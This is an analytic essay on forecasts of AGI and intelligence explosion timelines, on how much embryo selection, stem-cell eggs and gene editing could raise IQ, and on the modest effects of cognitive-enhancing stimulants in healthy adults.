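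These interviews are better for understanding the arguments than for counting opinions. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The AI Impacts sample is much larger, but it includes too few people from the companies that do the most advanced work.

### What a conditional median of 2050 means

Readers could easily take the Forecasting Research Institute's result to mean that experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The figure is lower, because the experts gave 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and they gave that only an 80% chance. The two numbers have to be multiplied:

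chance by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

The institute also reported that, if AGI arrives this century, the experts see a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The same calculation gives these results:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between those years, the overall median would be about 2057, seven years later than the published one.

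Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the panelist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 100%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%. If the same six answers belonged to different panelists, the median could instead be 50%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

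The experts were also predicting what their fellow panelists would say, because the event happens when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. That could be years after a system first meets the definition. The missing 20% therefore covers the possibilities that AGI never arrives, arrives after 2100, or arrives without the panel accepting it. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already corrected its description of another question after readers pointed out that it had presented a prediction about the panel's opinion as a plain probability.

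The meaning of "AGI" is also in some doubt, because the main text of the institute's article describes the 90th-percentile standard, while a footnote describes AI that beats the top human performance on most non-physical work. A forecaster who had the footnote's harder standard in mind should give a later date.

### How wording moves the date

The AI Impacts survey's forecast date for machines doing every occupation is 56 years later than its date for machines doing every task, a gap that is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation at the same time or soon after.

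Sarma and colleagues say the question about occupations also requires companies to put the machines to work, which would explain a delay. But AI Impacts asked when machines "could be built" to do any occupation, which doesn't require anyone to build or buy them. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. People may think of a task as something narrow, like translating a page, and of an occupation as a person who handles whatever comes up. If so, they remember more of what AI can't do when they're asked about occupations.

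AI Impacts also varies how it asks for a date. It asks half of the respondents for the year by which an event has a given chance of happening, and the other half for the chance that it happens by a given year. In 2023, the first group's median answer for a 50% chance of AI that could do every task was 2043. The second group's median answer was a 30% chance by 2043 and didn't reach 50% until 2063, so the difference in wording moved the forecast by 20 years.

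Statisticians then have to combine the answers, which brings in further choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey. A few respondents had given such enormous numbers that the average wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, so a plain average of years is useless. AI Impacts averaged probabilities instead. By that method, the chance that machines could do every occupation didn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski used medians and combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate:

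| Chance that machines can do all human work | Every task, original method | Tasks and occupations combined, Adamczewski's method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2103 |

Journalists mostly reported 2047 and ignored the later date for occupations. Adamczewski is right that this was selective. But his own estimate, 2073, is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and he has only moderate confidence in that step. The 2073 date is most useful as a measure of how uncertain the researchers are. For the year 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%.

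### Predictions of the explosion itself

All of these dates are for AGI or something like it, and an intelligence explosion could come later, earlier or never. Few surveys have asked about it directly. In the first AI Impacts survey of researchers, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports that only 29% of these researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely than not to be broadly correct, while 50% thought it unlikely or very unlikely to be.

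Those answers are ten years old, and researchers may have changed their minds. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews, most often because of limited computing power.

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that, by 2029, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Experts in AI forecasting put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The estimate rose to 18% when the forecasters were told to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts had started at 20%.

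The conditional answer separates the superforecasters' doubts about AI's abilities from their doubts about the feedback loop. Even if AI became that good at research, they thought there was an 82% chance that progress wouldn't triple. They doubted the strength of the feedback loop at least as much as they doubted AI's abilities. METR later found a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, which is a substantial part of the way to a tripling, though at only one company.

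The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters the broader question of how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, electricity is a technology of the century, agriculture is a technology of the millennium, and the rise of humans is an event of the epoch, the top level. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by then, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. The scale measures the effect on society rather than the speed of AI research, but a singularity in Vinge's sense would surely belong at the top. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

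### The record of past predictions

Some of the predicted dates for superhuman machines have already passed. Good wrote in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. It wasn't, though forecasts described only as "more probable than not" should turn out wrong fairly often. Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, ends in four years. Kurzweil's dates are 2029 for human-level AI, which is three years away, and 2045 for the singularity.

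Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 was once extreme. In 2016, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task. Respondents to later surveys gave 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, closing more than half of the gap with Kurzweil's date. Most of that movement came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The shift shows that a consensus of researchers can be very unstable, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil was right, since opinion could still move back.

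In the best-known study of older predictions, from 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Human-level AI hadn't arrived, so nobody could score most of the predictions. Armstrong and Sotala could show only that experts' dates looked much like non-experts' dates, and like the dates that had already failed. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, therefore slightly overstated the evidence in using a 2012 study with the same 15-to-25-year finding to argue that experts predict AI no more accurately than the public does.

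By their standard, two of today's group forecasts look suspicious. The AI Impacts median was about 18 years away when researchers gave it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's was 24. A date that far off is convenient for a forecaster because it's soon enough to be interesting but late enough that nobody will check it for a long time. Clark's forecast for 2028 at least avoids this problem.

Recent panels have made the opposite mistake about narrower achievements:

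- **Mathematics competitions:** In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it that month, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) acknowledged.
- **Difficult programming problems:** On a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.
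- **Length of task:** In spring 2026, the institute's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.
- **Famous open problems:** VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 thought it would take AI 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI reported a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, after three.

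The last of these depends on whether OpenAI's solution holds up. If it does, it will also have surprised the institute's 2025 panel, whose median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040.

On all these questions, the panels expected slower progress than occurred, but the questions aren't a random sample. People notice a benchmark when AI beats it unexpectedly, and developers work hardest on the benchmarks that attract attention. Bolder forecasters have also been wrong, since events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. The panels' mistakes therefore don't mean that the most aggressive forecast is right.

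It's also unclear who forecasts best. Superforecasters predicted the result of the mathematics competition less accurately than experts did. In 2026, superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Nobody can yet check how well any of these groups predicts AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of it, so nobody can tell whether events that forecasters call 40% likely happen 40% of the time. They still give some weight to the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power. Metaculus forecasts, for example, went from about 50 years away to about five. But forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, so the methods are less independent than they look.

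### How much room to leave for a distant date

Good's date for machines matching the whole of human intelligence was too early, while recent panels' dates for AI doing specific, testable tasks were too late. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for the panels' mistakes could therefore repeat Good's. People have previously mistaken success at a hard, narrow task for a sign that general intelligence was close.

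The best reason to allow for a distant date is that AI may lack an ability nobody has identified yet. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that almost 70% thought superintelligence did. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that current models couldn't produce ideas that change a discipline, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. If such an ability is missing, forecasters have no trend to extend, because nobody can say how long an unknown idea will take to find.

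But even if AGI needs a breakthrough, it could come soon. About 66% of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52% thought it needed a breakthrough, at least 18% must have believed both. Perhaps, like Patel, they expect AI to help find what is missing.

A sensible forecast also has a long tail, because an event can come decades later than expected but can't come earlier than today. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. By AGI he means AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He leaves the other 25% for later dates, mostly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

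Because of this tail, forecasters who reason consistently can still find their dates receding, which sceptics often mock. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2034, Alexander will have to drop the half of his probability that came before that year. Half of what remains falls before 2045, so after waiting eight years he'll have a new median another eleven years away.

Likewise, a forecaster who knows that their estimate will be earlier next year should move it earlier now. The AI Impacts medians have moved earlier in every round since 2016, which suggests that many researchers react to progress only after seeing it. The rounds sampled different researchers, and three changes are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone using the 2042 figure should at least adjust it for what has happened since December 2024.

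The list of things AI can't do has also shrunk quickly. In the summer of 2025, one researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that AI was about five doublings away from a time horizon of 40 hours. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, more than three of those five doublings. Some of the interviewees had also said that AI discovering new algorithms was the kind of evidence that would change their minds.

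How far this should move the date depends on what is being forecast. The panels' worst misses were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can usually check the answer. There's little reason to make the same correction for plumbing or nursing, which AI Impacts' "every task" includes. An intelligence explosion needs AI to do AI research, much of which is programming, but doesn't need it to do plumbing or nursing. So the dates for AGI, which depend on the work AI takes longest to learn, could be about right even if an intelligence explosion comes much earlier.

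A date after 2050 still deserves more than a negligible probability, because the people who have been most wrong about benchmarks might be right that judgement and original ideas are harder for AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what would count against such dates, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or doing more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research by August 2026.

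## How much genetic enhancement could raise intelligence, and when

If AI doesn't start an intelligence explosion until after 2050, parents and doctors will have decades to try genetic enhancement first. Couples can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, but choosing the top one would probably add only a few IQ points. Larger gains would require methods that don't yet work in people, such as growing eggs from skin cells or editing hundreds of genetic variants at once.

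### What IQ and polygenic scores measure

Psychologists set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, about 2% score above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

The IQ scale ranks people but doesn't measure an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 150 isn't 50% more intelligent than average. It also gets less reliable towards the top, because too few people score there for psychologists to calibrate the tests well. It is a poor measure of research ability, since test questions take minutes and have known answers, while a research problem can take years and may have no answer. People with higher scores tend to have more education and more demanding jobs, but nobody knows how much more a scientist would discover with ten extra IQ points.

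Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the result. They then add up the effects for one person:

polygenic score = sum over all variants of (effect of one copy × number of copies the person has)

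*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) uses height to show how small genetic effects add up. A typical variant changes a person's height by about a millimetre or less, but a score built from 12,000 places in the genome has a standard deviation of about 4 cm.

The usual measure of a polygenic score's accuracy is R², the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. An R² of 0.10 means the score accounts for 10% of the variance in IQ, and the other 90% comes from genetic variants it misses, the environment and chance.

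### The gain from choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, and the doctors then implant the embryo with the highest one. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo follows in three steps:

1. Across the population, the part of IQ that the score predicts has a standard deviation of 15 × √R².
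2. Embryos from one couple differ less, because they all draw on the same two genomes. If people choose partners without regard to these genes, half the genetic variance lies within families, so the standard deviation among the embryos is 15 × √(R²/2).
3. The highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, i(n) standard deviations above the mean. This number is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

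Multiplying gives:

expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 points. With an R² of 0.50, it is 1.54 × 15 × 0.5, or about 11.5 points. The second figure matches the best-known estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and assumed that the predictable part of IQ had a standard deviation of 7.5 points among each couple's embryos. That corresponds to an R² of 0.50, far above that of any existing score.

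| Number of embryos | Gain at R² = 0.10 | Gain at R² = 0.20 | Gain at R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 11.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10.9 points | 15.4 points | 24.3 points |

Selecting from more embryos brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises the gain by less than two-thirds, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by less than a third. Visscher and colleagues cite a calculation that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by one standard deviation, which is consistent with a polygenic score with an R² of about 0.12. With an R² of 0.20, about 750 embryos would be enough, but that is still far more than any couple can produce today.

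### Why parents would get less

In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues tested embryo selection with theory, simulations and data from real families. They estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores available then would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. They also studied large families, some with as many as 20 children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

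Scores also predict less within families than between them, because parents' genes are correlated with the homes they provide. If well-educated parents tend to carry certain variants and also read to their children more, the weights given to those variants in a score built from unrelated people will include some of the effect of the reading. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing among them. For this reason, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* bases its estimates on accuracy within families.

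In a 2022 study of the education of about three million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found that a score's direct effect was only about half as strong as its overall association with education. If the same were true for IQ, the 5-point gain at an R² of 0.10 would fall to about 2.6 points.

Most couples also have fewer than ten embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen puts the median at around five, and some of those are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. He calculated that the best genetic score available in 2016 would have added about 3 IQ points if the top-scoring embryo of ten always led to a birth. When he modelled two groups of real IVF patients, including all the losses, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one and 0.68 in the other.

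### The best score on sale

Scores have improved since then. Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, described its score in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (April 2026). The score predicted 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, earlier scores had predicted at most 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities.

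Herasight's researchers also compared siblings, which is the right test for embryo selection. Among 4,642 British pairs, the score was only about 12% weaker within families than in the population. The reasoning test has just 13 questions, so each result partly reflects luck that can't be predicted from genes. After correcting for this and adding a smaller American sample, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.448 with underlying ability within families. Squaring that gives an effective R² of 0.20, which the formula converts to a gain of 7.3 points for the best of ten embryos and 5.5 for the best of five. Without the correction, the gain for the best of ten would be 5.8 points.

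Outsiders can't fully check the 16.4% figure because the company withheld the details of its method as a trade secret. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included those details. The editor published it anyway, but warned that nobody could independently verify how well the score predicts. The researchers repeated their analyses with a score built from public data, which supports their general conclusions but doesn't confirm the 16.4%.

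The British siblings are also a slightly easy test. The researchers kept them out of the data used to build the score, but the siblings belong to the same study and took the same reasoning test as the people in that data. The American sample is more independent, but it contains only 736 pairs, all aged nine or ten. Within its margin of error, the gain for the best of ten could be from about 4.7 to 8.6 points. Other researchers have seen larger losses within families, and if Herasight's score lost half its strength instead of 12%, the gain would be about 4 points.

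The score would work less well for many parents because its data came from people of European ancestry. Its effect was about a third weaker in African Americans and 41% weaker in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 people. A gain of 7.3 points would shrink to about 4.3 for an East Asian couple.

IVF losses would reduce all these gains. If they cut them by the same proportion as in Branwen's model, the average patient would gain between 1 and 1.7 points. Young couples who go through IVF several times just to collect embryos could gain considerably more.

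The result for any one child is very uncertain too. If a couple gets the full 7.3 points, and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a typical value, the chosen embryo would have about a 70% chance of growing up to score higher than an unselected sibling. The effects on outcomes other than IQ scores are smaller. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations, which would add only about 0.17 standard deviations of education, based on Herasight's own sibling data.

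Even a small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the share above 145 would nearly triple. Stephen Hsu, co-founder of the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, apparently had this in mind when he spoke of children with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT", a remark quoted by Martschenko and Trejo (2026) in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. But only IVF patients can select embryos, and Branwen doubts IVF will ever account for more than about 10% of American births. If a tenth of children gained 5 points, the national average would rise by half a point.

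Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. The first child whose parents had used polygenic screening was born in 2020, and the practice remains unusual. The professional societies cited in *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* say the technique isn't ready for fertility clinics. Many countries allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. Martschenko and Trejo complain that companies that offer polygenic screening in the United States face hardly any regulation. Ishii (2026) wants governments to consider banning the practice, with a possible later exception for serious diseases that begin in adulthood (*Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*).

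### Growing eggs from stem cells

If scientists could make eggs in the laboratory, a couple could have hundreds of embryos without repeated surgery to collect eggs. Scientists would take skin or blood cells from a woman, turn them into stem cells, multiply these, and then turn them into eggs. *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a SynBioBeta interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, reports that he considers this technique a priority, because even accurate scores achieve little when parents have few embryos.

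With Herasight's score, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 points and the best of 500 about 14. The losses in IVF would matter less, since with hundreds of embryos the second and third best are almost as good as the best. Cost then becomes the limit. In 2016, Branwen put the price of testing at about $200 per embryo, so testing 500 embryos instead of 100 would have cost another $80,000 for 2.5 more points.

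Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but human eggs are harder to make. An egg matures over months inside a follicle, surrounded by supporting cells that scientists have to supply or imitate. The egg's DNA also needs the right chemical marks to control which genes are active in the embryo. Benson-Tilsen calls this "epigenomic correctness" in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* and treats it as one of the main problems for the whole field. An error in these marks could leave a child with a serious developmental disorder even if every letter of the DNA were correct.

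Progress has been slower than some researchers hoped. Branwen's analysis, based on the technology of 2016–17, reported that some researchers had begun to talk of helping infertile couples within five or ten years. Different versions of EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* give a Metaculus median of 2033 or 2036 for the first birth from a stem-cell egg or sperm. Parents probably won't be able to order hundreds of embryos right after the first birth, because doctors would want to see that the children were healthy.

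### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Stem-cell eggs and sperm would also allow scientists to breed several generations of embryos without anyone being born. Shulman described the modern version of this idea, iterated embryo selection, in 2009:

1. Scientists create embryos from several unrelated donors and choose those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
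3. They combine these to make a new set of embryos, and choose again.
4. After enough rounds, doctors implant one of the final embryos.

The gains from each round add up, so at 7.3 points a round, ten rounds would in theory add 73 points, or almost five standard deviations. If each round took six months, ten would take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary human generations. The EA Forum article therefore calls the process a possible path to superintelligence.

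The real gain would be smaller, for three reasons. Each round uses up some of the genetic variety that selection depends on. Selection also favours variants whose effects researchers have overestimated. Finally, many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with nearby variants that do. Every new generation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs, so the score becomes less accurate.

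Nobody knows whether the genetic effects would keep adding up so far outside the normal range, because researchers measured them in people who mostly score between 70 and 130. Visscher and colleagues' model found that a very large change in a trait could substantially reduce survival or fertility if evolution has favoured middling values. An embryo might not be viable. Stem cells also pick up mutations as they grow, and could accumulate many over ten rounds.

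Prospective parents might also dislike how distantly related the child would be to them. Starting from one couple would mean crossing siblings, which leads to inherited disease, so the scientists need other donors. With eight donors, each would contribute an eighth of the child's DNA, as much as a great-grandparent does. Crossing the final embryos with the parents' own eggs or sperm would make the child more closely related to them but lose much of the gain.

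Branwen thought repeated selection was more than ten years away and might take decades, and he guessed it would cost between $1 million and $100 million. It needs every step of the stem-cell technique to work reliably many times in a row, so it is very unlikely to arrive before stem-cell eggs do. If the first birth from such an egg comes in the mid-2030s, a first child from repeated selection before the mid-2040s would be fast progress.

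He also considered cloning, which needs no polygenic score. A clone has the donor's genes but not the same upbringing or luck, so clones of the highest-scoring people alive would on average score somewhat lower than their donors. He put the gain at three to four standard deviations, or 45 to 60 IQ points. That is more than embryo selection can now achieve, but cloning can't produce anyone much beyond the existing human range. Many countries ban human cloning, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

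### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only choose among variants the parents or donors already carry. Gene editing could change an embryo's DNA directly, with tools such as CRISPR, which cuts or alters DNA at a chosen place.

Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of editing up to ten variants for each of several diseases. They ranked the variants by effect multiplied by how common the harmful version is, and edited the highest-ranked first. Ten edits cut the predicted lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. For depression, ten edits cut the risk only from 15% to 9%.

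They didn't model intelligence, but they considered it a conceivable target, and their method gives a rough idea of the gain:

average gain from one edit = 2 × effect of one copy × frequency of the less favourable version

The 2 is there because everyone has two copies of each gene. Visscher and colleagues say a single variant usually changes a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. If half of all copies in the population are the less favourable version, one edit adds about 0.15 points on average. A hundred edits would then add at most about 15 points, roughly as much as choosing the best of 750 embryos with Herasight's score. Returns diminish less steeply with editing than with embryo selection, so several hundred edits could in theory take a child well beyond the normal range.

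Intelligence is a harder target than heart disease. For cholesterol, the model predicted a fall of five standard deviations from only five edits, because some people carry rare gene variants that strongly protect them. Nobody has found a variant that raises intelligence nearly as much.

Editing must also target the variants that cause the effect. Selection can use a variant that merely sits near the causal one, because the embryo normally inherits both, but editing that neighbour would not produce the effect. Visscher and colleagues say that scientists know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. If two of ten edits for intelligence went to the wrong variants, the gain would fall by a fifth, and the mistaken edits might do harm in other ways.

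Each additional edit adds risk, because gene-editing tools sometimes change DNA in the wrong place. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a harmful mistake, a child with 100 edits would have a 63% chance of at least one. An embryo may also divide before editing is finished, leaving some cells edited and others not. This is called mosaicism, and a test on a few cells could easily miss it. If scientists could make eggs or sperm from stem cells, they could avoid the problem by editing the stem cells, checking them thoroughly, and using only the correctly edited ones.

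Correct edits can be harmful too. Most variants affect several traits, and one that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Herasight found no sign that a high genetic score for intelligence is associated with autism or most other psychological problems, which is mildly reassuring. But it studied ordinary children, none of whom had hundreds of favourable variants in a combination that had never occurred naturally.

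Visscher and colleagues think that in about 30 years, around 2055, it could be technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants. They base this on how quickly gene editing has improved since CRISPR appeared in 2012. Engineered versions of CRISPR can already make dozens of edits in one cell, though not with the precision an embryo would need. A reply in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), objected that the risks were considerable and the benefits uncertain. Visscher and colleagues had made the same point about their own assumptions, and called it highly uncertain whether such editing would ever be practical or desirable. So 2055 is a guess about when the tools might exist, and safe use on healthy embryos would come later, if at all.

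### The embryo-editing companies and the law

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make immune to HIV. He went to prison for three years. American law still forbids creating a baby from an edited embryo, and Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* reports that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit it.

A few American start-ups are working on the technology in the laboratory anyway. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a September visit to Origin Genomics in New York, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos with inherited disorders and test which gene editors can repair the fault. Cathy Tie, the chief executive, called an experiment to get an editor into cells with a breast cancer mutation "the very first step". Undark's *The Push for Artificial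 Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics, an earlier company Tie co-founded, closed in March because the founders fell out. It also names Bootstrap Bio among the start-ups that have considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies.

Preventive, in San Francisco, has more money. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* reports that the company has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive has reportedly considered doing some research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules are looser. Its founder says it has no current plans to implant edited embryos and will publish its safety results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials.

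Neither Origin Genomics nor Preventive says it is trying to raise intelligence. Origin says it only researches severe inherited diseases, many of which come from a fault in a single gene. Repairing one well-understood fault is far easier than changing hundreds of variants with tiny effects. But Origin is also trying to reduce mosaicism and off-target changes, and editing embryos for intelligence would require solving both problems. Some people in the field are openly interested in editing embryos for intelligence. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, about 100 scientists, investors and others discussed genetic engineering, including engineering smarter people.

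The laws could change, since opinion already varies widely between countries. In one international survey, 64% of Indians favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. In an American survey of 6,800 people, only 17% thought heritable editing was morally wrong. Visscher and colleagues suggest that governments might come under pressure to allow enhancement if they feared being outcompeted by countries that did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the public also had doubts about IVF until the first healthy baby was born in 1978, when approval rose sharply. A disaster could have the opposite effect, just as He Jiankui's experiment led to calls for a moratorium.

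### Editing adult brains

Editing genes in the brains of adults would avoid both the wait for children to grow up and the objection that an embryo can't consent. The patients also wouldn't pass the changes on to their children. British and American regulators have already approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, so the law is less of an obstacle than it is for editing embryos.

The sickle cell treatment works because doctors can take blood-forming cells out of the body, edit them and put them back. They can't do that with a brain, so the gene editors would have to enter it from the bloodstream or by injection, and then reach a large share of its roughly 86 billion neurons. Doctors might use modified viruses to carry the editors, but the immune system learns to attack the viruses, which makes repeated doses difficult.

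Even perfect delivery of gene edits to an adult's brain might raise intelligence very little. Many of the variants that affect intelligence probably do so while the brain is growing, by influencing how many cells form and how they connect. Changing them in a 30-year-old wouldn't repeat that growth. Researchers can't use polygenic scores to tell which variants still matter in adulthood, because they build the scores from people whose variants haven't changed since conception.

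Enhancement would also have to be safer than a blood treatment. A patient with sickle cell disease may accept serious risks, including those of chemotherapy, because the illness is painful and shortens life. Regulators would be much less willing to let a healthy scientist risk brain damage or cancer for a few IQ points. Visscher and colleagues say that existing treatments target genes with large effects. They say nobody knows whether editing in living people will ever work for traits that depend on thousands of variants, particularly in tissue as hard to reach as the brain. They expect editing in the body to be much cheaper and safer in about 30 years, but that forecast is for treatment in general and gives no date for raising an adult's intelligence.

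## Brain implants, drugs and brain emulation

Drugs, implants and brain emulation do not require waiting for children to grow up, as genetic enhancement does. But some of them may only give people better access to tools. Controlling a computer by thought does not make someone more intelligent than using a keyboard does, and healthy people can use a keyboard without surgery.

### What stimulants do for healthy people

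Some healthy people take prescription stimulants to study or work. The best known are methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder under names such as Ritalin, and modafinil, which keeps people awake. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined trials in healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. They divided the difference in scores between drug and placebo by the standard deviation to make different tests comparable. The last column converts these effects into ranks.

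| Drug and ability | Effect, in standard deviations | Share of undrugged people an average person would outscore |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 55% |
| Modafinil, updating of memory | 0.28 | 61% |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 58% |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 66% |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 67% |

On an IQ-like scale, the overall effects would be about 2 points for modafinil and 3 for methylphenidate. These are not gains in IQ, because the trials tested abilities such as attention and memory shortly after people took the drug.

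Older estimates were sometimes much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 review, cites an effect of 1.4 standard deviations for methylphenidate, over three times the largest effect in the table. It still concludes that drugs work no better than sleep, exercise or computer training.

The small effects could also be due to flaws in the tests. Two researchers who had reviewed the evidence on modafinil argued in PsyPost (2015) that healthy people do so well on simple tests that there's little room for a drug to help. When they took this into account, the benefits for attention, learning and planning seemed clearer.

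In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a much harder task. Participants had to choose among items of different values and weights to pack the most value into a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. They found the best solution only about half the time, which left plenty of room for a drug to improve their results. On methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine, they spent longer on the problem and tried more steps, but packed less value than on placebo. Their searches became more random, and those who did better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

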